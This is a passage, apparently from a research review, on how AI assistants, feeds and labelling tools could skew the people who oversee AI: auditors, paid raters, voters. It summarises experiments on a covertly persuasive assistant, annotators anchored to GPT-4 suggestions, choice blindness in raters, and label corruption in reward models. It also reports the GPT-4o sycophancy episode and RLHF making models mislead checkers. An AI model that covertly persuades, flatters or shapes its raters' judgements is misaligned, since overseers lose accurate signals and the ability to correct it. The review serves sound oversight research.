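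The second term can also change outside the experiment. Velez and colleagues expect that mainly people with a strong interest in politics will bring it up with a chatbot, and such people rarely change their minds. A chatbot that slips a point into a conversation about something else also makes a much weaker case than one that argues for nine minutes. In their eight-week trial, a chatbot that raised its case only when the conversation allowed had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli likewise argues that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to real campaigns.

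Some overseers, however, have to read what the AI writes as part of their job. Suppose a developer gives an auditor an AI-written summary of files too sensitive to share, and the auditor spends two days reading it. The share exposed is then close to 100%, and the auditor reads with at least as much care as a paid participant. The survey experiments describe that situation better than a study of casual chatbot use does.

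Which experiment applies depends on who wrote the briefing and why. If a model summarised the files without any instruction to persuade, the nearest match is the default history summary, which had a small and uncertain effect of 0.14 SD. If the developer asked the model to emphasise what went well, the nearest match is the one-sided search summaries, which had an effect of about 0.25 SD. The much larger effects of conversation are relevant only if the auditor can question a chatbot that defends the company.

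A briefing can also be longer than the material in any of these experiments. The most persuasive conversations in the British study contained about 22 factual claims, and a long briefing might contain 200. At 0.3 points per claim, that briefing would produce an implausible shift of 60 points, so the relationship must level off somewhere, but no one has tested where.

The comparison group would also be different in an audit. Most of the conversation experiments compare people who heard a case with people who heard nothing about the subject. An auditor without the AI briefing would read something else, such as the original files or a summary by the company's staff, and those could be slanted too. Auditors also have more expertise than survey participants and more time to check claims. Overseers can also be warned about AI persuasion, and such warnings cut its effect by about half in the experiments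 reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

Finally, a shift in attitude does not reliably predict a shift in ratings or audit findings, which are behaviours. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A briefing that moved an auditor's opinion of a company by 0.25 SD might change the audit report by more than that, or not at all.

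## Trials of AI assistants in everyday use

In the survey experiments on persuasion, the researchers chose the subject that participants discussed. People who use an assistant in daily life choose their own subjects, so a company that wanted to influence their views on a subject would have to wait for them to raise it or insert it into unrelated conversations. Grok inserted one in May 2025, when it added claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Such blatant insertions are easy to spot. In an eight-week trial, Velez and colleagues tested the less obvious approach of waiting for users to raise the subject.

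### A covertly persuasive assistant

The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and ran it on the commercial models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In summer 2026 they recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. For four weeks all participants used an ordinary version and earned money for tasks such as planning a trip or fact-checking a political claim. They could also import their preferences from the AI they already used.

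The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks, and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. One group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. Another 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The remaining 1,422 had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against whatever view they already held of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The assistant was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and money.

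| Shift towards the side the AI argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions on UBI combined | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Share taking that side on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.07 SD, and it counts as statistically significant because the researchers preregistered a one-sided test. Seven weekly surveys during the trial showed no effect and no sign of one building up.

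The timing of the final survey favoured the open conversation, because participants answered minutes after it ended, while their last covert message could have been weeks old. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded over a month as much as effects did in the British conversation experiments, it would still be about 0.14 SD, roughly four times the covert effect.

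### Why eight weeks had so little effect

The models could persuade people. In a test before the launch, a single open conversation about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. But while the trial was running, Simon (2026) pointed out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that it may be harder to turn that ability into real-world influence. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The covert assistant did badly at both steps.

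The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, or two of the average participant's 65. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. That raised the share to 60% by the end, but the assistant never brought up UBI with the other 40%. It would have had even fewer chances to bring up most other political issues. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

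Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people who heard the argument because of the instruction:

0.034 SD / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The calculation assumes that the instruction affected opinion only through those conversations. Even so, the result is about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

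People with more exposure didn't change their opinions more either. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the assistant to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the two groups' opinions moved by similar amounts. This is useful evidence about ordinary users, but much weaker evidence about someone who would have a hundred such conversations, because it compares people who had roughly one with people who had roughly two.

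A more likely reason for the weak effect is that the messages themselves were weak. The sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations, and they appeared in the middle of a discussion about something else. When the assistant argued against UBI, it often began by conceding the policy's benefits.

The effect may also have faded between conversations. The covert effect was 0.10 SD among people who had given the assistant an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had given it one in the previous seven days. Velez and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the main result, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from people who don't. But if the pattern is real, the full-sample figure understates the influence on a paid rater who consults an assistant in the morning and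 rates answers in the afternoon.

### What participants noticed

Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the assistant 0.13 SD higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 SD higher for bias, and was 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this would risk losing customers. The only evidence for that is what people said they would do, as the covert group trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

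These averages don't show how many people suspected the assistant was biased. A rise of 0.12 points on a five-point scale could come from a few participants who were sure of it or from many who were faintly suspicious. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal et al., 2026) argues that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one. That was true here in absolute terms, because participants rated the open conversation 1.55 SD higher than a neutral one for trying to persuade them. But the open conversation was about twelve times as noticeable as the spread-out persuasion and about ten times as persuasive, so spreading the argument out did little to hide it relative to its persuasive effect.

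The researchers also used a publicly available reward model to estimate which approach users would prefer. They took 437 messages that had led the covert assistant to mention UBI, generated openly persuasive replies to them, and scored both sets of replies. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. Training on user ratings would therefore tend to discourage open advocacy. The test did not compare covert replies with ordinary ones, so it is unclear whether such training would also discourage passing mentions of UBI.

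### When a task supplies the topic

In an earlier experiment on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant during the four weeks of familiarisation, so the topic did not have to come up on its own. They instructed the assistant to argue to a randomly chosen part of the sample that social media is good for mental health. It gave the rest a balanced account.

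The instructions also covered web search. In both groups, the assistant encouraged people to switch search on. The one-sided version then worded its queries to find evidence of benefits and featured the sources that supported its case, while the balanced version searched for both benefits and harms. The table shows how far the one-sided version moved people towards a favourable view of social media, compared with the balanced one.

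| Time since the first survey | All five questions | Doubt that scientists agree social media is harmful | Opposition to a ban for under-16s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instructions still active) | 0.17 SD | 0.19 SD | 0.05 SD (not significant) |
| Three weeks | 0.10 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Eight weeks | 0.06 SD (not significant) | 0.11 SD | 0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Nine weeks | 0.03 SD (not significant) | 0.07 SD (not significant) | 0.00 SD (not significant) |

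The initial shift of 0.168 SD was about five times the covert effect on views of UBI. After three weeks, 60% of the shift remained (0.101 SD), and by nine weeks it was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this experiment, which began as a check that the platform could assign instructions at random, so it deserves less weight than the main trial.

Participants changed their beliefs about the evidence more than their views on policy. They became less sure that scientists consider social media harmful, but no more opposed to banning children from it. An official who researched AI in this way might misjudge how far experts agree about a risk without changing their view on a particular rule. That mistake could still affect a later decision about whether a new risk deserves an inquiry.

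This experiment comes closer than the UBI trial to measuring contamination because it compared people who did the same task with two specified versions of an assistant. Unlike the UBI instruction, it also changed which sources people saw. The one-sided version both argued and searched selectively, so the researchers can't tell how much of the shift came from each.

### Whom people ask after weeks of daily use

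An assistant can also affect overseers without taking a side, by changing whom they turn to for advice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both an AI and a person.

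| Daily topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People came to prefer AI for the kind of conversation they had been having with it. Daily use alone did not shift the preference, since the group with non-personal topics hardly changed. Shi and colleagues analysed only the preference about personal issues, but if the same holds for work, an auditor who asks an assistant about model failures every day might become more inclined to ask it and less inclined to ask a colleague.

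The result is limited because it rests on what people said they would do and because most of the 2,539 people who enrolled were missing from the analysis. The groups also differed more at the start than random assignment would usually produce, perhaps because of who dropped out. The analysis adjusts for each person's initial preference, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

In a shorter trial at Google DeepMind, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had no information about the participant, another had access to the earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or to how many impossible suggestions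 they accepted from it. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice.

Those rising ratings matter for oversight because users' ratings are part of the human signal. The version without personal information did not change between the first day and the fifth, but people rated it more competent by the end. They may have learned to use it better, which would justify the higher ratings. The topic also changed daily, and because every participant used a chatbot, Akbulut and colleagues cannot separate the effect of using it from the effect of answering the same questions five times.

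Participants also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and subject experts for advice, but the group whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile stayed as comfortable with friends and experts as before. The researchers suggest this may be because a chatbot working from a file of personal data seems more like a machine, and so is a less obvious substitute for a person.

Some people appear to turn to each other more when they lose access to AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely (0.10 SD) and met more people in person. In 7.7% of their written comments, they described going to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The study was about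 social life and well-being, not opinions, but it is relevant to oversight because an overseer might learn from colleagues that an assistant has left something out.

### How far the results apply to overseers

Voters are the overseers who most resemble the people in the UBI trial. Most voters have little reason to ask an assistant about AI regulation, so an assistant told to argue about it covertly would seldom get the chance. A reasonable first guess is that this kind of persuasion would have almost no effect on them.

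An overseer who asked an assistant ten questions a day about AI systems, five days a week, for eight weeks would give it 400 chances to influence their views, while the average participant in the UBI trial heard about UBI twice. The assistant's whole answer would also be about the relevant subject, rather than a sentence or two at the end of a reply about taxes. The social media experiment is a better guide to this case than the UBI trial, though it lasted about a week and its participants had no professional knowledge of the subject. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) recorded 770 Italian adults in four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics. That is closer to how an auditor would use an assistant, but the study had no control group, so its data can't establish how much the conversations changed anyone's mind.

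The UBI trial also did not vary what people read. Everyone saw the same economics story in the news digest, whatever their assistant's instructions. A trial of AI-selected reading would vary the digest, for example by giving one group more stories about AI failures than another. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant drawing on biased sources could have larger effects than theirs did.

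The main results also did not cover salience, meaning whether UBI came to mind when participants thought about unemployment. They covered only whether participants supported it. A 54-word mention is a poor way to change someone's opinion of a policy, but research on news coverage suggests it might be enough to remind them that the policy exists.

The trial included one measure of opinion about AI itself, an index of seven questions. The covert group differed from the others by 0.052 SD, which was not statistically significant. This is unsurprising because the hidden instruction was about cash payments. The result leaves open what an assistant could do if its instructions concerned AI companies or the rules that govern them.

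Finally, the assistant argued against each person's existing view of UBI. Opponents moved 0.057 SD towards the policy and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. Because there were more supporters, average support rose by less than 0.01 SD. A company that wanted lighter regulation would have its assistant argue the same side to everyone, which would produce a correlated error. The size of that error would depend partly on how the assistant affected people who already agreed with it. Velez and colleagues assigned no participants to hear arguments for a view they already held, so they could not measure this effect.

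## Studies of raters and the ratings they give

The trial of the covertly persuasive assistant measured opinions about a cash payment, and inferring ratings from opinions requires a further guess. Other studies have measured labels and ratings. Most of these studies concern the direct channel, in which people see an AI's output while they judge it or shortly before. Only two experiments come close to testing the ambient channel, and neither changed what raters read in daily life.

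### Labels that a model suggests

Developers and social scientists often ask people to check a model's labels instead of producing their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the labels. Their 410 annotators made over 7,000 annotations of excerpts from recorded community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from conversations among people in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and the annotators marked which of 20 themes each excerpt touched on, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

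Some annotators worked without help, while others saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form. A majority of the annotators without help chose 40% of GPT-4's themes. Among those who saw GPT-4's themes, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the form displayed them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

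The annotators felt more confident with suggestions and believed they understood the task better, but they did not work faster. Most accepted the suggestions, which were plausible. Carelessness is not a good explanation, because they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as before (roughly 12% of the time).

The new labels made the model look better. Developers commonly score labelling models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the labels people chose and adds fewer others. The same set of GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. On one theme, health education by community organisations, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

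The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about New Yorkers' reasons for their vaccine decisions. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts out of 200 in which someone based the decision on data. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which moved this theme from the least common personal motive to tied for second most common.

The assisted labels may have been better. The themes are open to interpretation, unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, and suggestions may have helped annotators notice something they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers to check the labels against. But even if the assisted labels were more accurate, a developer couldn't use them to measure how good GPT-4 is, because GPT-4 helped to produce them.

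Checking whether the annotators agree would not reveal the problem either. All five chose the same GPT-4 label 8% of the time when they worked alone and 38% of the time when the form had highlighted it. Many research teams treat agreement as a sign that labels are reliable, but here it rose because everyone had seen the same suggestion. If that suggestion is wrong, the annotators' errors are correlated, and adding a sixth annotator would not correct them.

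The annotators were online workers with no special knowledge of the communities. Experts might have rejected more of the suggestions, but no experts took part in the experiment.

### Errors that remain without the AI

A developer could avoid this problem by hiding the model's output until people have given their own answer. This prevents the current suggestion from influencing the answer, but earlier suggestions could still influence it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) examined whether people pick up an AI's bias and apply it to new cases.

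In one experiment, people looked at 12 faces for half a second and said whether the group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but a first set of participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. Fifty new people then did the task alone and chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. Next, they did 300 rounds with the network, in which they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. Their initial answers in each round were "sad" 56% of the time on average, and 61% of the time in the last 50 rounds.

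A comparison group saw other people's answers instead of the network's and did not become more biased. The difference came partly from the network's stronger bias and partly from how participants regarded the network. When the researchers told participants that the network was a person, the bias still grew, but only to 55%.

The network exaggerated the bias in its training data because the data were noisy. In a further test, the researchers added a bias of 3 percentage points to otherwise correct labels, and a network trained on them showed a bias of 3 points. When they added the same bias to random labels, the network called every group sad. A network that can't find a real pattern does best by always giving the slightly more common answer. Reward models are a different kind of network with a different task, but human preferences are noisy too, so a reward model could exaggerate a small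 bias among raters in a similar way.

People were poor judges of how much the AI had influenced them. In another experiment, they estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right, alongside an algorithm that was accurate, one that was erratic, and one that overestimated by about 25 points. Working with the biased algorithm raised their estimates by about 2 points, and working with the accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Relative to the variation in people's scores, these two effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more.

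The AI was present throughout these experiments, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the bias lasted. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, switched the AI off. Their participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether images of tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and wrong advice on the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light. The task was easy, and people who worked alone misjudged those ten samples about 6% of the time, compared with 35% for people with the AI.

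Everyone then classified 25 more samples without help. On samples of the type the AI had always got wrong, the error rate was 18% among people who had worked with the AI and 5% among those who had not. So nearly half of the extra errors remained after the AI's help ended. In a second experiment with the same kind of samples, almost all of the extra errors remained. The error rate was 37% while people had the AI's help and 33% afterwards. People also showed the same bias on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had given no advice.

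Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the second of these experiments, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the advice. Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. They still got 29% of the misleading samples wrong while the AI was advising them, and 19% afterwards.

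The unaided phase came straight after the aided one, so these experiments measure carry-over within a single session. The participants were students and online workers, and a radiologist with years of practice would have much more experience to weigh against ten pieces of bad advice. But the pattern of errors matters for oversight even if experts make fewer of them. Participants missed the cases that the AI got wrong and almost no others, and a test of overall accuracy would not show this overlap.

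### Choices that raters do not notice changing

Raters would be easier to influence if they held their preferences loosely. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether they do. The study used a method called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and sees whether they object. In an earlier experiment, people chose the more attractive face from two photographs, and most did not notice when the researchers handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice.

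Wu asked 50 online workers to each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers, as paid raters do. After some of the choices, the next page showed the selected answer and asked why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

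The explanations suggest that the headline figure overstates how many people were fooled. In 21% of the swapped trials, the explanation drew on the answer the participant had rejected. In 35%, it matched the answer they had chosen, so they may have remembered their choice without noticing the swap, or decided not to complain. In another 36%, the explanation was too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it". Participants may also have missed the swap because the page showed only one answer, without its A or B label, and people do not expect to be deceived in a survey.

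The sample is also small. The reported margin of error, from 86% to 94%, was calculated as if the 200 trials were independent. But each person contributed four of them, and all the detections came from 11 people, so the true uncertainty is wider.

The experiment suggests that many raters lack a firm reason for preferring one unfamiliar answer to another, so a tone, a headline or a recent story could sway their choice. It doesn't show that 91% of ratings are wrong, because rating platforms don't swap their raters' choices. Wu did not test consistency directly by asking the same people to rate the same pairs again a week later. The participants agreed with the pairs' original raters only 56% of the time, but two people can disagree and each be consistent.

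Replacing human raters with AI models would not solve the problem. Wu told fifteen models, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu described their choice correctly and then urged them to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Some models also relied on their own written reasoning to detect the false statement. When Wu removed that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of the false statements, up from under 2%.

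### How many labels have to be wrong

Wu also measured how much unreliable choices damage a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 published comparisons of chatbot answers, reversed a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result. For a small model, reversing 16% of the comparisons halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers, relative to training on the unaltered data. For a model about 23 times larger, the gap halved when 33% were reversed.

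These figures are roughly what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. When raters' preferences are mild, reversing a share *s* of labels at random shrinks the score gap to about 1 − 2*s* of its original size, so reversing about 25% of labels halves the gap. The share needed to halve it could be even higher for the much larger reward models that companies use.

The usual quality check barely detects the damage. Developers test a reward model on comparisons that were not in its training data and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

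| Labels reversed at random | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model changed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy falls slowly because it counts only which answer scores higher, not by how much. A reward model can lose half its margin and still rank most pairs correctly. The clean model was also wrong about a third of the time, so many of the changed preferences offset each other, with some correcting its errors and others introducing new ones.

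The loss matters once a developer uses the scores to choose between answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 questions and had each reward model select the answer it scored highest. The clean reward model rated the corrupted models' selections steadily lower as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption it rated them no higher than randomly chosen answers. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen an improvement.

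Reversing the labels on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when Wu reversed a random half of all labels. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed its preference on 23%. This pattern makes contamination more worrying, because an outside influence would have the most effect on close calls. A rater who has read a week of stories about compliance costs will still reject an incoherent answer, but the stories could change which of two accurate answers about a bill the rater prefers.

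Wu's test reversed labels in both directions, while contamination from a shared feed would push them in one. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A and a random fifth of all labels are reversed, 12 votes move from A to B and 8 move from B to A, so A still leads with 56. If a feed instead moves a fifth of A's supporters to B and nobody the other way, A loses with 48. The corruption curve therefore measures how robust a reward model is to noise, but probably overstates its robustness to contamination.

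Statistical tests can detect even 10% corruption, but only if the developer trains several reward models for comparison or already has a set of labels known to be clean. Few developers ordinarily have either. Wu mentions a fault in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated answers. Correcting the fault changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found it by inspecting the data by hand, months after the collection's release.

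### Ratings from people who use chatbots

Developers also train on ratings from ordinary users, who, unlike paid raters, have no instructions and can rate whatever they like for any reason. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and soon withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

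OpenAI traced the problem partly to user ratings. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI admitted that together they had weakened its main reward signal, a point the programmer Willison (2025) highlighted. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

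User ratings also helped the update pass its final test. Before a release, OpenAI gives a new model to a small group of users and looks at their thumbs-up rates, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of the company's testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because users in this trial rated it favourably. The trial relied on the same kind of ratings as the training, so it was not an independent check. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter them, and the flattery then registers as an improvement in the trial.

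OpenAI called this an early assessment, and because it had made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The case is still valuable because it happened in a widely used product, and because the company had set aside the judgement of the people who noticed the fault.

Other evidence supports the idea that users like being agreed with. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and co-authors, who found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone. The answers also increased people's trust in the AI, preference for it and dependence on it.

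Users may even approve of conversations that leave them worse informed. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and co-authors (2026) of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Users gave favourable ratings to some conversations in which their beliefs, values or actions moved further from reality. This resembles the case of Bob, who approves of conspiracy theories once he has become a conspiracy theorist. But the study was observational, so users may have liked something else about the conversations, such as the chatbot's warmth or its willingness to go along with their plans.

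### Training that learns what convinces raters

If raters can be wrong about an answer, training on their ratings can reward a model for convincing them instead of for being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported an early demonstration in which standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who checked them, though nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Research that Mitchell and colleagues review suggests how this could happen, since users often take fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer is accurate.

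Later work found that training can go wrong even when raters judge every answer sensibly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model that gave two kinds of answer whenever a question contained the words "can you". About half of those answers were good and mentioned AI, while the rest were poor and didn't mention it. The researchers collected four answers to each of 5,120 questions, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained on the best and worst of each four.

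In 41% of the resulting pairs, the winning answer mentioned AI and the losing one did not. The reverse was true in only 0.1%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually chose the one that didn't mention AI, so it was not favoring the word itself. Human raters showed the same pattern, with figures of 36% and 1%. They chose the better answer each time, and better answers were more likely to mention AI.

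The reward model could not distinguish the two. In new pairs of answers that were similar except that one mentioned AI, it scored that one higher 77% of the time. Training the chatbot on those scores raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. In further tests, the researchers replaced the mention of AI with sexist claims, praise for particular brands, or a stated wish for self-preservation, covering nine biases in all. Generating several answers to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one made all nine biases more common.

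Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, and when they removed it, the bias did not grow. The experiment therefore shows what would follow from such a link, but not how often one arises by itself. Existing methods for making training more robust removed the bias only when they also made the answers worse.

The result shows a limit to what better raters could achieve. Even careful raters with no contamination would have produced much the same labels, because a comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why. Asking raters for reasons, or for separate scores on accuracy and slant, would supply some of the missing information, though Wu's participants readily gave reasons for choices they had not made.

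### What raters have seen beforehand

In each experiment described so far, people responded to the AI output they were judging, or to output from the same system on the same task. None concerned raters' general reading. Two other experiments tested whether something raters see beforehand can change their judgement of different material.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studied whether raters' beliefs about an AI's abilities affect which behaviour they prefer. One group watched a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the rules and overtook smoothly. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of new clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, fast in one and cautiously in the other. Fast driving is preferable only if the car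 is skilful enough to do it safely.

People who watched the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who watched the good driver. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash would have the more cautious preference about 65% of the time, assuming no ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so it is unclear whether the crash made people warier, the good driving reassured them, or both.

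The exclusions weaken the result. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 138 (46 in each group), and they used only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. A video that changes what people prefer may also change how confident they are, in which case the remaining answers are not comparable between groups.

Raters' beliefs about how often an agent makes random moves can affect the trained system as well as the ratings. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent learned from artificial raters' preferences how to cross a grid beside a cliff. An agent that never made random moves earned an average of 7.9 points when the raters knew this, but only 1.7 when they believed it moved randomly 30% of the time. An agent that moved randomly half the time did worst with raters who thought it did so only occasionally, because they taught it to walk too close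 to the edge.

Like a news story, the video changed what people believed about a system before they rated it. A rater who has read all week about chatbots giving dangerous medical advice might likewise prefer answers that tell the user to see a doctor. But a story read days earlier would probably have less effect than the video, because participants watched the video moments before the task and the researchers then asked them which skills the car needed to learn, which drew attention to its failings.

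The other experiment, by Glickman and Sharot, used images of the kind people see while scrolling. The researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the people it depicted were White men. Some of the 100 participants saw these pictures three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while others saw abstract patterns. Before and after, everyone picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from sets of six real faces. White men's share of the picks rose from 32% to 38% after the AI pictures and fell from 28% to 27% after the patterns.

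This is closer to the ambient channel because the participants looked at a skewed selection without consulting the AI or receiving advice from it. But they knew the pictures were meant to show financial managers, and they answered a question about financial managers immediately afterwards. Some may have treated the pictures as information about the profession, or guessed what the researchers wanted. In ordinary use, a rater's feed covers many subjects, and hours or days pass between reading it and giving a rating.

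A real test of the ambient channel would assign raters to different feeds for a week or more, then have them compare chatbot answers under normal instructions. If each rater made one choice, the experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who chose B. More choices per rater would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because a person who leans towards B on one question about regulation will probably do so on the next.

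Developers could get a rougher answer from ratings they already hold. If raters see some of the same pairs every week, a developer could check whether their choices changed after a widely reported AI accident, and whether they changed more on questions related to it. Many other things would change that week too, and the comparison would measure the effect of the news as a whole, not of how a particular feed selected it. But it would use ratings of AI that the developer's own raters gave after reading what they normally read.

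## How much AI-selected information reaches overseers, and how slanted it is

An experiment that assigned raters to different feeds would measure how much a feed changes its readers' ratings. The effect on oversight as a whole also depends on how many overseers get their information from such feeds and whether the selection leans in one direction. Surveys cover exposure fairly well for the general public, but much less well for raters, laboratory staff and officials.

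### How many people get news through AI

Ranked feeds reach a very wide audience. The Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, used a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its annual Digital News Report. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), 54% of them used social media and video networks for news, slightly more than used television (52%) or news organisations' own websites and apps (51%). Young adults are especially likely to get news from TikTok, a video app with a ranked feed. Matsa's *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (2026) reported that 39% of Americans under 30 regularly do so, up from 9% in 2020.

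AI search summaries reach people who never chose to use AI. Eddy (2026) reported in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults said in August 2026 that they came across these summaries at least sometimes. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Fewer people read them. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reported that 60% said they ever did.

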